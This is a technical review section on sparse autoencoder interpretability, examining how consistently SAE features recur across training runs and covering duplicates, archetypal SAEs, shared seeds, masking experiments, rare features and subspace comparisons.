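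Choi and colleagues saw a high score of this kind while testing ConSDL, their method without an encoder. With dictionaries of 12,288 latents, they compared the full method with a version that lacks the extra loss term for pushing similar directions apart:

| Base model | Extra loss term | Duplicate latents | Average similarity of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | 5,564 | 0.85 |
| CLIP | yes | 1 | 0.78 |
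| Pythia-160M | no | 3,191 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-160M | yes | 0 | 0.81 |

On both base models, the version with thousands of duplicates had the higher similarity score. On CLIP, duplicates made up 45% of its dictionary. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates, that version's score fell, while the full method's score stayed high. Someone choosing by similarity alone would have picked the version with fewer distinct directions.

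Duplicates can also occur in only one of the two runs. Nearest-neighbour matching then counts all the copies as recurring, because they can share a partner. But latents that share a partner are not always duplicates. On CLIP, Choi and colleagues found a ReLU latent that responds broadly to beer-related objects. Five ConSDL latents have a similarity of at least 0.7 to it, but respond to narrower features, including bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Their similarity to one another is only about 0.5, close to the 0.7 × 0.7 expected if each combines the shared beer direction with an unrelated detail. They also fire on only partly overlapping sets of images. It would be misleading to count them as five recurrences of one feature or to discard four of them as copies.

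Near-duplicates seem to be rare in ordinary TopK SAEs, so they are unlikely to explain much of the recurrence there. Lim and colleagues found about 0% at every sparsity level they tried. Choi and colleagues report many duplicates mainly for ReLU SAEs and for MP-SAE, a type that selects latents one at a time. Across the six existing types they tested, an average of only about 5% of latents were dead or duplicated. Duplicates could more easily have inflated the 81% stable share that Gerasimov and colleagues report for L1 SAEs, because that figure uses nearest-neighbour matching and the L1 loss allows copies.

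One correction would be to remove duplicates before calculating the rate. Gerasimov and colleagues use a suitable procedure when pooling features from several runs. It goes through the latents one by one and keeps a latent only if its similarity to every latent kept so far is below 0.7. This procedure would keep all five beer latents. The resulting count of distinct features is only approximate, however, because it depends on the order of the latents and on the threshold.

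### Archetypal SAEs

If two runs start from the same random dictionary, every direction has a perfect match before any training, and the repeatability rate is 100%. Agreement after training is therefore evidence of a common solution only to the extent that the starting dictionaries differed. This point is central to a dispute about archetypal SAEs.

An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed building them from the data instead. Their method first uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters, to find the centres of clusters of activation vectors. It then makes each direction a weighted average of these centres:

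D = WC

Here each row of C is a centre and each row of D is a direction. The weights in each row of W are never negative and add up to 1, so each direction is a weighted average of the centres. For example, if the centres are (2, 0) and (0, 2), weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give the direction (0.5, 1.5). All such averages lie inside the region that the centres enclose, called their convex hull. Training adjusts W and keeps C fixed. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance outside the hull, which improves reconstruction.

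Fel and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the image model DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 directions. The average similarity of paired directions was 0.927 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.542 for a TopK SAE, and both explained about 89% of the variance. They argued that the hull causes this difference by stopping directions from drifting into parts of the space unrelated to the data.

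Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the agreement to the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' published code, W starts as the identity matrix, so each direction starts at one of the centres. Runs with the same centres therefore start with identical dictionaries. The runs have different encoders and process the data in different orders, but the score compares only the decoder directions. The TopK SAEs in the comparison lacked this advantage because each started from its own random directions.

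Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs that start apart move together. To test for stabilization, they tracked the average distance between nearest neighbours (1 minus the cosine similarity) in SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. Archetypal SAEs with shared starting points stayed at a distance of zero throughout. When each archetypal run had its own random weights, the distance started at about 0.88, a similarity of 0.12, which is close to the chance level for a dictionary of this size. After 50 million tokens it had fallen to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The hull seems to have slowed the convergence of the archetypal runs.

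In a second experiment, Brzozowski and Chung started ordinary TopK SAEs from the k-means centres, without the hull. They measured the average distance after one-to-one pairing, so lower values mean more agreement:

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
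| Archetypal, shared centres | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared start alone produced more agreement and better reconstruction than the archetypal SAE. The archetypal runs also diverged in this experiment, although they hadn't in the first one, so the hull doesn't reliably preserve the agreement that the shared start provides.

Cosine similarity can also make agreement look stronger than it is. It measures angles from the origin, so vectors that share a large average look alike even if they differ in ways that matter. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Brzozowski and Chung found an average similarity of 0.298 between k-means centres on DINOv2 and 0.362 on Pythia-160M. Both figures fell to about zero after they subtracted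 the average activation vector. An archetypal SAE keeps its directions near these centres, so a shared average can raise its score.

Fel and colleagues report standardising the activations, which would remove the shared average. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. The public code may differ from the code behind the published figures, so the published scores may not be inflated in this way. The argument about starting points doesn't depend on whether they are, because all the results above use activations with the average removed.

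The ablation covers only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, with a single set of training settings, so the hull might help elsewhere. On language models, though, Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction with the method, so they left it out of their comparison.

Archetypal SAEs may still be useful. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether an SAE would learn a separate latent for each kind of object. Archetypal SAEs identified the objects with 94% to 96% accuracy, compared with 80% to 83% for ordinary SAEs. This test doesn't compare runs, so the criticism of the stability score doesn't apply to it. A shared starting point can also make dictionaries easier to compare, but the resulting agreement isn't evidence that the data led both runs to the same features.

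### Shared seeds and data order

Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, has a similar problem. DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that a single random seed set the starting weights of every SAE in the collection. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, or over 2,000 if each sparsity level counts separately.

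A shared starting point can produce matches even between SAEs from different layers. In Gemma 2, as in GPT-2, each layer adds to a vector that passes through the whole model, so directions in neighbouring layers are comparable. With the same seed and dictionary size, latent 500 at one layer would start with the same direction as latent 500 at the next. If training barely moves either one, they will still match afterwards. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this contributed to the good results of Balagansky and colleagues, who matched Gemma Scope features between adjacent layers in 2024.

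The collection is also a poor source of independent runs at a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs with different sparsity levels for the same location in the model. These share a seed and trained on activations from a common store, though not always in the same order. A high match rate between two of them could reflect the model's features, the seed or the shared data.

Researchers can check whether two runs started from the same weights by counting matched pairs with the same index number, the clue in Ghosh and colleagues' examples. If the runs started independently, a random one-to-one pairing contains one such pair on average, whatever the dictionary size. Hundreds of same-index pairs would be strong evidence of a shared start. The check needs only the two trained dictionaries, with their features in the original order.

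Studies that give each run its own starting weights usually still keep the order of the training data fixed. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all did this, and Brzozowski and Chung found from Song and colleagues' code that Song's team did too. Both SAEs then receive the same examples at the same points in training, which may push their latents in similar directions. Lim and colleagues say that the shared order probably makes their seeds easier to match, and that they haven't tested whether stability holds under a different order.

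Some studies do vary the order. In Li's experiments on image models, the seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), it sets the weights and the choice of data samples. Comparing these results with those of fixed-order studies doesn't show how much the order matters, because the base models, types of SAE and measures of agreement also differ. A direct test would train SAEs with one recipe and many seeds, once with a shared order and once with a separate order for each seed. Recurrence rates from fixed-order studies may somewhat overestimate what a fully independent rerun would find.

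### SAEs trained on a random network

A test for learned features should fail when the model has none. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. They call this a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a brain-scanning experiment in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs.

Automatic explanations did not expose the problem. To produce and score them, one language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict whether the latent fires in other texts, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Latents from the random GPT-2 could still get high scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already reported this failure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. One likely reason is that a random network still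 gives each token its own vector, so a latent can respond to a particular word. A model can describe that pattern correctly even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

The repeatability test did distinguish the two networks. SAEs trained on the ordinary GPT-2 had a large share of stable features across a wide range of similarity thresholds. On the random GPT-2, the stable share was much smaller, and most features were unstable.

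This result also helps rule out some other explanations for recurrence. The SAEs for both networks had the same design and training procedure, including the shared data order, and Gerasimov and colleagues matched them by the same rule. If that procedure were enough to produce stable features, the random network should have had many of them too. The high stable share on the ordinary GPT-2 must therefore depend on how training changed its activations. Training may, for example, have crowded the activations into fewer dimensions, which would make accidental matches easier, so the control doesn't prove that every recurring latent is a feature the network uses. But the control does show an advantage of repeatability over automatic explanations, which can look convincing even for a network that has learned nothing.

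## What recurring features do that other features do not

Schmid and colleagues scored detectors on how distinctive their points were as well as on repeatability. Similarly, an SAE feature that appears in every run has little value if it barely affects the base model or if nobody can tell what it represents. On average, stable features affect the base model more and are easier to interpret than unstable ones, though there are important exceptions.

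### Removing stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much features contribute by masking them, or setting their activations to zero before the decoder computes the reconstruction. In each trial, they randomly picked N stable features and 4N unstable ones from the GPT-2 SAEs in their main experiment and masked each group separately. They measured the drop in explained variance. They also replaced GPT-2's original activations with the altered reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

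Masking the N stable features worsened both measures far more than masking the 4N unstable ones. Even removing many unstable features made GPT-2's predictions only modestly worse.

The groups differ in size because unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and are less likely to have very large activations. Removing equal numbers would take away much less total activation from the unstable group. Matching the number of firings alone would require about 2.4 unstable features for each stable one, so the four-to-one ratio removes more firings from the unstable group. Rarity therefore can't explain why removing unstable features does so little harm.

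Masking also shortens the reconstructed vector, which could harm predictions no matter which features it removes. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore ran the test with and without rescaling the vector to its original length.

Unstable features also contribute little as a group. The 8,550 or so stable features each fire on about 0.44% of tokens on average, so they account for roughly 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token, while the 1,600 or so unstable features account for about 3.

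One likely reason for the link between recurrence and contribution is the way SAEs learn. Training adjusts directions to reduce reconstruction error, so a direction that hardly affects the error gets little guidance and may end up somewhere different in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea by changing the loss to

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where r is the reconstruction error, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. With α at 0, this is the ordinary squared error. With α at 1, an error counts for less in directions where the activations vary a lot. If λ is negligible, an error along a direction with variance 100 counts only a hundredth as much as an equal error along a direction with variance 1. Raising α made fewer features unstable but substantially lowered explained variance. This supports the idea that many features are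 unstable because ordinary training has little reason to settle them.

Results for image models are more mixed. Li looked for features whose partners in all four other SAEs had nearly the same effect on the base model's output. Of the 640 features sampled in each setting, 50 met this test in layer 6 of DINOv2, 211 in SigLIP and 368 in the half-size DINOv2 dictionaries. Li then compared each SAE's recurring features with 200 random sets of equal size from that SAE. In layer 6 of DINOv2, the recurring features reconstructed more variance than every random set in all five SAEs, and in SigLIP they did so in four of five. In the half-size dictionaries they did so in only one, and in two of the others most random sets did better. More than half of the sampled features recurred in that setting, so the random sets contained many of the same features, which makes any advantage harder to detect.

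### Common and rare features

Features that fire often are more likely to recur. Song and colleagues grouped the paired features of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often they fire:

| Firings per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

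Similarities vary widely in the group of rarest features, with a standard deviation of 0.280, so some rare features recur very well. The group of most common features has a standard deviation of 0.087, but it contains only 33 features.

Song and colleagues used artificial data to study why frequency matters. They created 800 true directions in ten groups of 80, with the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. They then trained an SAE with only 80 latents, too few to represent every direction. The number of latents devoted to a group rose roughly with the group's frequency to the power of 1.34. By this formula, the most common group is 10 times as frequent as the rarest but gets about 22 times as many latents (about 36 compared with about 2). An SAE that can represent only 2 of 80 rare features can easily learn a different 2 from a different seed.

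The relationship between firing frequency and recurrence is less regular in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, also trained on Pythia-160M. The latents that fired most often had partners in all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often had none. Between these extremes, a sizeable number of unmatched latents fired more often than latents with partners in all eight, so frequency alone is a poor predictor of whether a particular feature will recur.

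SAE latents are supposed to fire sparsely, but the most frequently firing group in Song and colleagues' table includes latents that fire on up to 59% of tokens. Researchers have suspected that such dense latents are artefacts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that they tend to form pairs with opposite directions, and that each pair reconstructs one direction in the activations. When they removed the part of activation space these latents cover and trained new SAEs on the rest, few new dense latents appeared. If dense latents were only a by-product of training, the new SAEs should have produced them anyway. Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents have functional roles in the language model, so a high firing rate is not a good reason to discard a recurring feature.

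### What the explanations describe

Stable features are also easier to explain. Gerasimov and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-32B to write and score explanations of features. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. However, a perfect score is not a very demanding standard, because each score depends on only 14 texts.

According to their explanations, unstable features mostly respond to spelling, such as "Tor" or "Div" at the start of a word. Stable features more often respond to grammar or meaning, such as the phrase "so as to", reflexive pronouns, or words related to peace and calmness. Among explanations that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

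To test how well explanations alone reveal stability, Gerasimov and colleagues showed GPT-5 50 explanations of stable features and 50 of unstable ones, labelled 0 and 1 without saying what the labels meant. GPT-5 then labelled 100 new explanations, half of each kind, and got 88% right, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Judging by the word frequencies above, a rule that labels an explanation unstable whenever it contains "substring" would get about 64% right, so GPT-5 must have used other differences too.

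A feature that responds to spelling can still be useful. GPT-2's tokenizer splits many uncommon names into pieces, so the model may need to detect a fragment such as "Tor" to predict the rest. The explanations show what kind of pattern tends to be unstable, but they don't show that GPT-2 makes no use of it.

A feature seems to keep its meaning when its direction recurs, so an explanation written for it in one run should usually fit a close match in another. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate how similar the explanations of paired features were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, 4.12 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.71 for the least similar pairs, below about 0.11. Each average comes from only 20 pairs.

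Explanations may also predict a feature's effects better in SAEs with more recurring features. Jedryszek and Crook measured the correlation between a feature's explanation score and how well the feature steered the base model's text. The correlation was 0.060 in the ordinary SAE and 0.144 in the one trained with a weight penalty, which had a much higher recurrence rate. Both correlations are weak, and the study compared whole SAEs rather than recurring and non-recurring features within one SAE. Jedryszek and Crook attribute the better steering mainly to the smaller dictionary, which has fewer directions that could interfere.

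### Useful features that do not recur

Some features that appear in only one SAE are easy to understand. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this explanation, a language model predicted whether the latent would fire with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The latent's partner in the second SAE has a similarity of only 0.10 to it and seems to respond to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Predictions based on that explanation were 56% accurate.

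Paulo and Belrose selected such examples for contrast, looking for dissimilar pairs with a good explanation in the first SAE and a poor one in the second. The typical feature is less clear-cut. The average score across the SAEs was 72%, and features that appeared in more SAEs scored higher on average. But a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored well, so a single training run probably misses some features that a person could understand.

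Whole SAEs can also behave alike when few of their features match. Ghosh and colleagues compared their reference SAE, trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million. These are the shares of latents that passed the strict rule:

| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

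The SAEs' performance did not follow the same pattern. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference SAE's after training on 5 million activations, and generally very close after 25 or 50 million. When Ghosh and colleagues tested how well a single latent could identify a given concept, accuracy was broadly similar at every training size, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes beat the reference. Explanation scores showed no consistent trend with training size. Results varied more in tests that removed latents to change the base model's behaviour, but extra data did not reliably improve them.

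These results are compatible with the masking experiment, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared features within one SAE, whereas Ghosh and colleagues compared the performance of complete SAEs. A test for whether an SAE has a latent for a concept lets each SAE use its own best latent, so two SAEs can both pass with different directions. Recurrence may not matter much to a researcher who only needs a good reconstruction or a way to detect a known concept. It matters more to someone who draws a conclusion from a particular latent.

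### The risk of discarding rare features

The main danger of using recurrence as a quality filter is that it would remove rare features whose importance an average can't show.

Suppose a feature fires on 2 tokens in every million, and removing it raises the prediction loss on each of those tokens by 5, a very large increase. The average loss would rise by only 0.00001, so the masking test would show almost no effect, even if the feature controlled what the model did in a rare but dangerous situation. Explained variance has the same weakness. The finding that unstable features contribute little therefore applies to their average effect on ordinary text.

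Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency as a standard measure, but they also warn that features representing minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours may be less consistent between runs, and that researchers might overlook them as a result. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) names deception, outliers in healthcare and under-represented groups as areas where rare features matter. It argues that ordinary SAEs miss many rare concepts and that finding them with larger dictionaries could require billions of features.

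*Decoding Dark Matter* proposes training specialised SAEs on one subdomain instead. A concept that is rare in general text can be common in a suitable subdomain, so a specialised SAE is more likely to learn a latent for it. If frequency affects recurrence as Song and colleagues' results suggest, the feature should also become more repeatable. A researcher could check this by training several specialised SAEs before dismissing a rare feature as unstable.

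### Predicting stability from a single run

Estimating stability usually requires training several SAEs, which is expensive for large base models. Lim and colleagues asked whether one SAE contains enough information to predict which of its features will recur. For each feature they calculated six statistics:

- how often it fires
- its average activation when it fires
- its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which they call neighbour crowding
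- how much the reconstruction error rises on the tokens where it fires if they remove it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder offset, which affects how easily it fires

They used two other SAEs to label the features of the first. A feature counted as stable if it had a match in both and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out features with a match in only one and features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that combines the six statistics into a score.

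On Pythia-70M, with 64 active latents, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that it scored the stable feature higher in 86.9% of pairs of one stable and one unstable feature, compared with 50% for guessing. Firing frequency alone scored 0.610, neighbour crowding 0.816 and the effect on reconstruction error 0.802. The score for reconstruction error supports the masking result on a different base model, since features that contribute more when they fire are more likely to recur.

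Lim and colleagues had expected crowding to have the opposite effect. They thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while in a crowded region different runs could find different directions. Crowding would also be a bad sign for interest points, since points with similar surroundings are hard to tell apart.

One proposed explanation is that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run represents with many latents, while isolated features may arise by chance from initialization. The comparison of activations is evidence against the alternative explanation, that features in crowded regions match only by chance.

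The median correlation between stable features and their best matches is 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth. When Lim and colleagues also required a correlation of at least 0.5 with the match in both other SAEs, the predictor did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.872. Lim and colleagues did not measure importance directly, so these results don't show that crowded features represent more important concepts.

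The predictor also works on other base models. Lim and colleagues fitted it on Pythia-70M and then applied it to SAEs for two larger Pythia models and GPT-2 small. They compared the results with those of a predictor fitted to each model's own stability labels:

| Base model | Predictor from Pythia-70M | Predictor fitted to the same model | Firing frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
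| Pythia-410M | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

These figures depend on putting the statistics on a common scale. Lim and colleagues expressed each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its average in the new SAE. When they used Pythia-70M's averages and standard deviations on GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.414, worse than guessing. The effect on reconstruction error varied 142 times as much in GPT-2's SAE as in Pythia-70M's, so it outweighed the other statistics. Rescaling requires only one SAE for the new model, so researchers need to train several SAEs only for the model used to fit the predictor.

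Prediction worked less well across training lengths. A predictor fitted after 50 million tokens scored at most 0.697 on the same SAEs after 1 billion tokens. By then, the share of labeled features that were stable had risen from 15% to 76%. In SAEs with 256 active latents, even a predictor fitted to those SAEs reached only 0.708. The task was also easier than it would be in practice because it left out features that recur in some runs but not others. The predictor can help researchers decide which features to check first, but they would still have to retrain the SAE to confirm that a particular feature recurs.

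### A dictionary built from stable features

If stable features contribute most to reconstruction, an SAE made from them should reconstruct activations well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled directions from several runs and built an SAE starting from the most repeatable ones. It reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. For comparison, they also built SAEs from the least repeatable directions in the pool and others from a random selection.

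The SAE built from randomly selected directions did slightly worse than the one built from the most repeatable directions. The SAE built from the least repeatable directions did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same short time.

The scores on the four standard tests of usefulness, where higher is better, show where the most repeatable version gains and loses:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
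|---|---|---|
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing an unwanted correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Affecting one class without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled SAE has better explanations, as expected from the differences between stable and unstable features, but it does slightly worse on the two tests that involve removing latents. None of the four tests focuses on rare features, which this method is especially likely to leave out.

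## Whether directions, groups of features or subspaces recur

A feature with no match in a second dictionary may be absent from it, or the second dictionary may divide the same content differently. For example, one SAE might have a single latent for words that start with L, while another has one latent for capital L and one for lower-case l. Matching latents one by one can't reliably tell these cases apart, so some researchers test whether groups of features or subspaces recur.

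A single direction recurs if one latent in the other dictionary points nearly the same way. A group recurs if several latents in the other dictionary together respond to the same inputs and add the same content as the original latent or latents. A subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of a group's directions, recurs if a group in the other dictionary can form the same vectors, even if no two individual directions match.

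### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one broad latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a split for the letter L in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital. To detect such splits, they build a classifier from the single most useful latent, then from the best two, and so on. For the letter L, accuracy jumps when the second latent is added.

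In absorption, a broad latent stops firing on some inputs because a narrower latent covers them. Another Gemma SAE has a latent that fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A second latent fires on "short", and its direction has a small "starts with S" component. Its similarity to the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth of the broad latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

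Absorption makes an SAE sparser, because "short" activates one latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial data built from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an L1 SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 kept the right direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of both directions. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

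The usual matching rule can miss this change. Suppose one run absorbs feature 0 in this way and another keeps the two features separate. The latents for feature 0 have a similarity of 1, and those for feature 1 have 1/√2, or about 0.707, so both pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. But the latent for feature 0 fires on 25% of inputs in one run and 20% in the other, so someone using it as a detector would get different results.

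Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, propose a way to match groups of latents. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. An algorithm distributes the weight of each latent in one dictionary among the latents of the other, so that each latent in the second dictionary receives a total equal to its own weight. The algorithm penalizes sending weight to dissimilar latents and looks for a plan with a low total penalty. This is a version of optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving goods from suppliers to customers as cheaply as possible.

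In the artificial example, the optimal transport plan would send 80% of the broad latent's weight to its counterpart and 20% to the latent that absorbed part of its role. When a latent splits, each narrow latent receives weight in proportion to its share of the original latent's squared activation. If a latent splits into three equal parts that never fire together, each part's activations have a similarity of only √(1/3), or about 0.58, to the original's. A test that requires a single partner with similar activations would find no match, but the transport plan would show that the three parts together cover the whole latent.

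These results assume that the plan includes only the latents involved in the split or absorption. In a full dictionary, the plan divides the same total weight among all latents, so unrelated latents can change it. The result also depends on whether the plan compares directions or activations. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that these two comparisons can disagree completely even when both SAEs reconstruct everything perfectly.

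### Dictionaries of different sizes

Splitting is most common when researchers enlarge the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a larger dictionary contains new features or only finer versions of the old ones, using eight GPT-2 small SAEs that had between 768 and 98,304 latents.

Their first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent contributes something the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that content and now counts it twice. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they use cosine similarity as a shortcut. Latents whose nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a similarity below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction, while those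 with a higher similarity usually made it worse. This gives the 0.7 threshold some practical support, but only for these SAEs. For two Gemma SAEs, the threshold was closer to 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE reconstructs activations much less accurately on inputs where this latent fires. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%, which closed about half the gap between the two SAEs.

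The remaining latents overlap with ones in the smaller SAE, so they have to replace those latents rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a similarity above the threshold, then swapped each connected group together. By adding the novel latents first and then swapping groups, they could move step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. Each step improved the reconstruction on average.

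Dictionaries differ mainly because of their size, not because of retraining. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7.

In some of the connected groups, one latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, which does not fit splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and two of them fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent solution, although it contains no extra information. If the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and equally strong, "blue square" is just similar enough to "blue" to count as a recurrence under a nearest-neighbour rule with a threshold of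 0.7.

To find out whether real latents are combinations of this kind, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rewrites each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing each part with its nearest latent from a similarly sized SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate.

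Leask and colleagues define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They conclude that no single dictionary size yields such a set, because small dictionaries are incomplete and many of the latents in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task. When they used single latents to identify known concepts, the effect of dictionary size varied across datasets.

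The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones contain combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions and, like any SAE, has its own sparsity limit and dictionary size. Its results show that the Einstein direction has a short, readable description in terms of other directions, but not that GPT-2 builds the concept from those parts.

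A larger SAE can contain novel latents, which capture information that a smaller SAE missed. It may also split a broad latent into several narrower ones. Other latents, such as "blue square", only recombine what the smaller SAE already represented.

### Different directions, same subspace

Two dictionaries can also represent the same content with no matching directions at all. Suppose one dictionary contains the three axes of ordinary space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another contains the same axes after a rotation:

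(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

These directions also have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Their similarities to the original axes are their entries, so the highest is 2/3, or about 0.67. No pair reaches 0.7, so the repeatability rate is zero. But both sets span three-dimensional space, so every vector is a weighted sum of the directions in either set.

Rotation has less effect in a plane. Turning two perpendicular axes by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). Each has a similarity of 0.707 to at least one of the original axes, so the rate is still 100%. The effect grows with the number of dimensions, because a direction in a k-dimensional subspace can be equally far from all k axes, with a similarity of 1/√k to each. This similarity is 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.125 in 64.

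The two dictionaries in the three-dimensional example differ in how sparsely they represent a given vector. The vector (1, 0, 0) needs one latent from the first dictionary but all three from the second, with activations of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. Most SAEs can't produce the negative activation. If the base model's activations usually lie along the original axes, the sparsity requirement should lead every run to the first dictionary. Different runs should learn different directions only if several dictionaries give similar sparsity and reconstruction, or if training gets stuck before finding the best one.

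To compare subspaces, researchers need a score that ignores which directions each dictionary uses. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses one that, for two subspaces with k dimensions each, is

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

The columns of U are k perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span one subspace, and the columns of V do the same for the other. The numerator is the sum of the squared similarities between each column of U and each column of V. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the three-dimensional example, the nine squared similarities add up to 3, so the overlap is 3/3, or 1.

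### Unstable features in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features arise because different training runs find roughly the same region of activation space but divide it into different directions.

They first measured how many dimensions the unstable features occupy. Their measure, effective rank, is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the matrix of directions, as a share of the total. If a set of directions is spread evenly over ten dimensions, its effective rank is 10. Across the 96 GPT-2 SAEs, equally large sets had an average effective rank of about 498 for unstable features and 621 for stable ones, out of a possible 768. The unstable features therefore occupy a smaller part of the space, but not a small one.

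Gerasimov and colleagues then looked for the same region in other runs. For each SAE, they found the r dimensions that capture the most variance among its unstable directions, and measured how much of the variance among another SAE's unstable directions those dimensions capture. Dimensions from one run approximated the unstable directions in other runs well, even though the individual directions had almost no matches.

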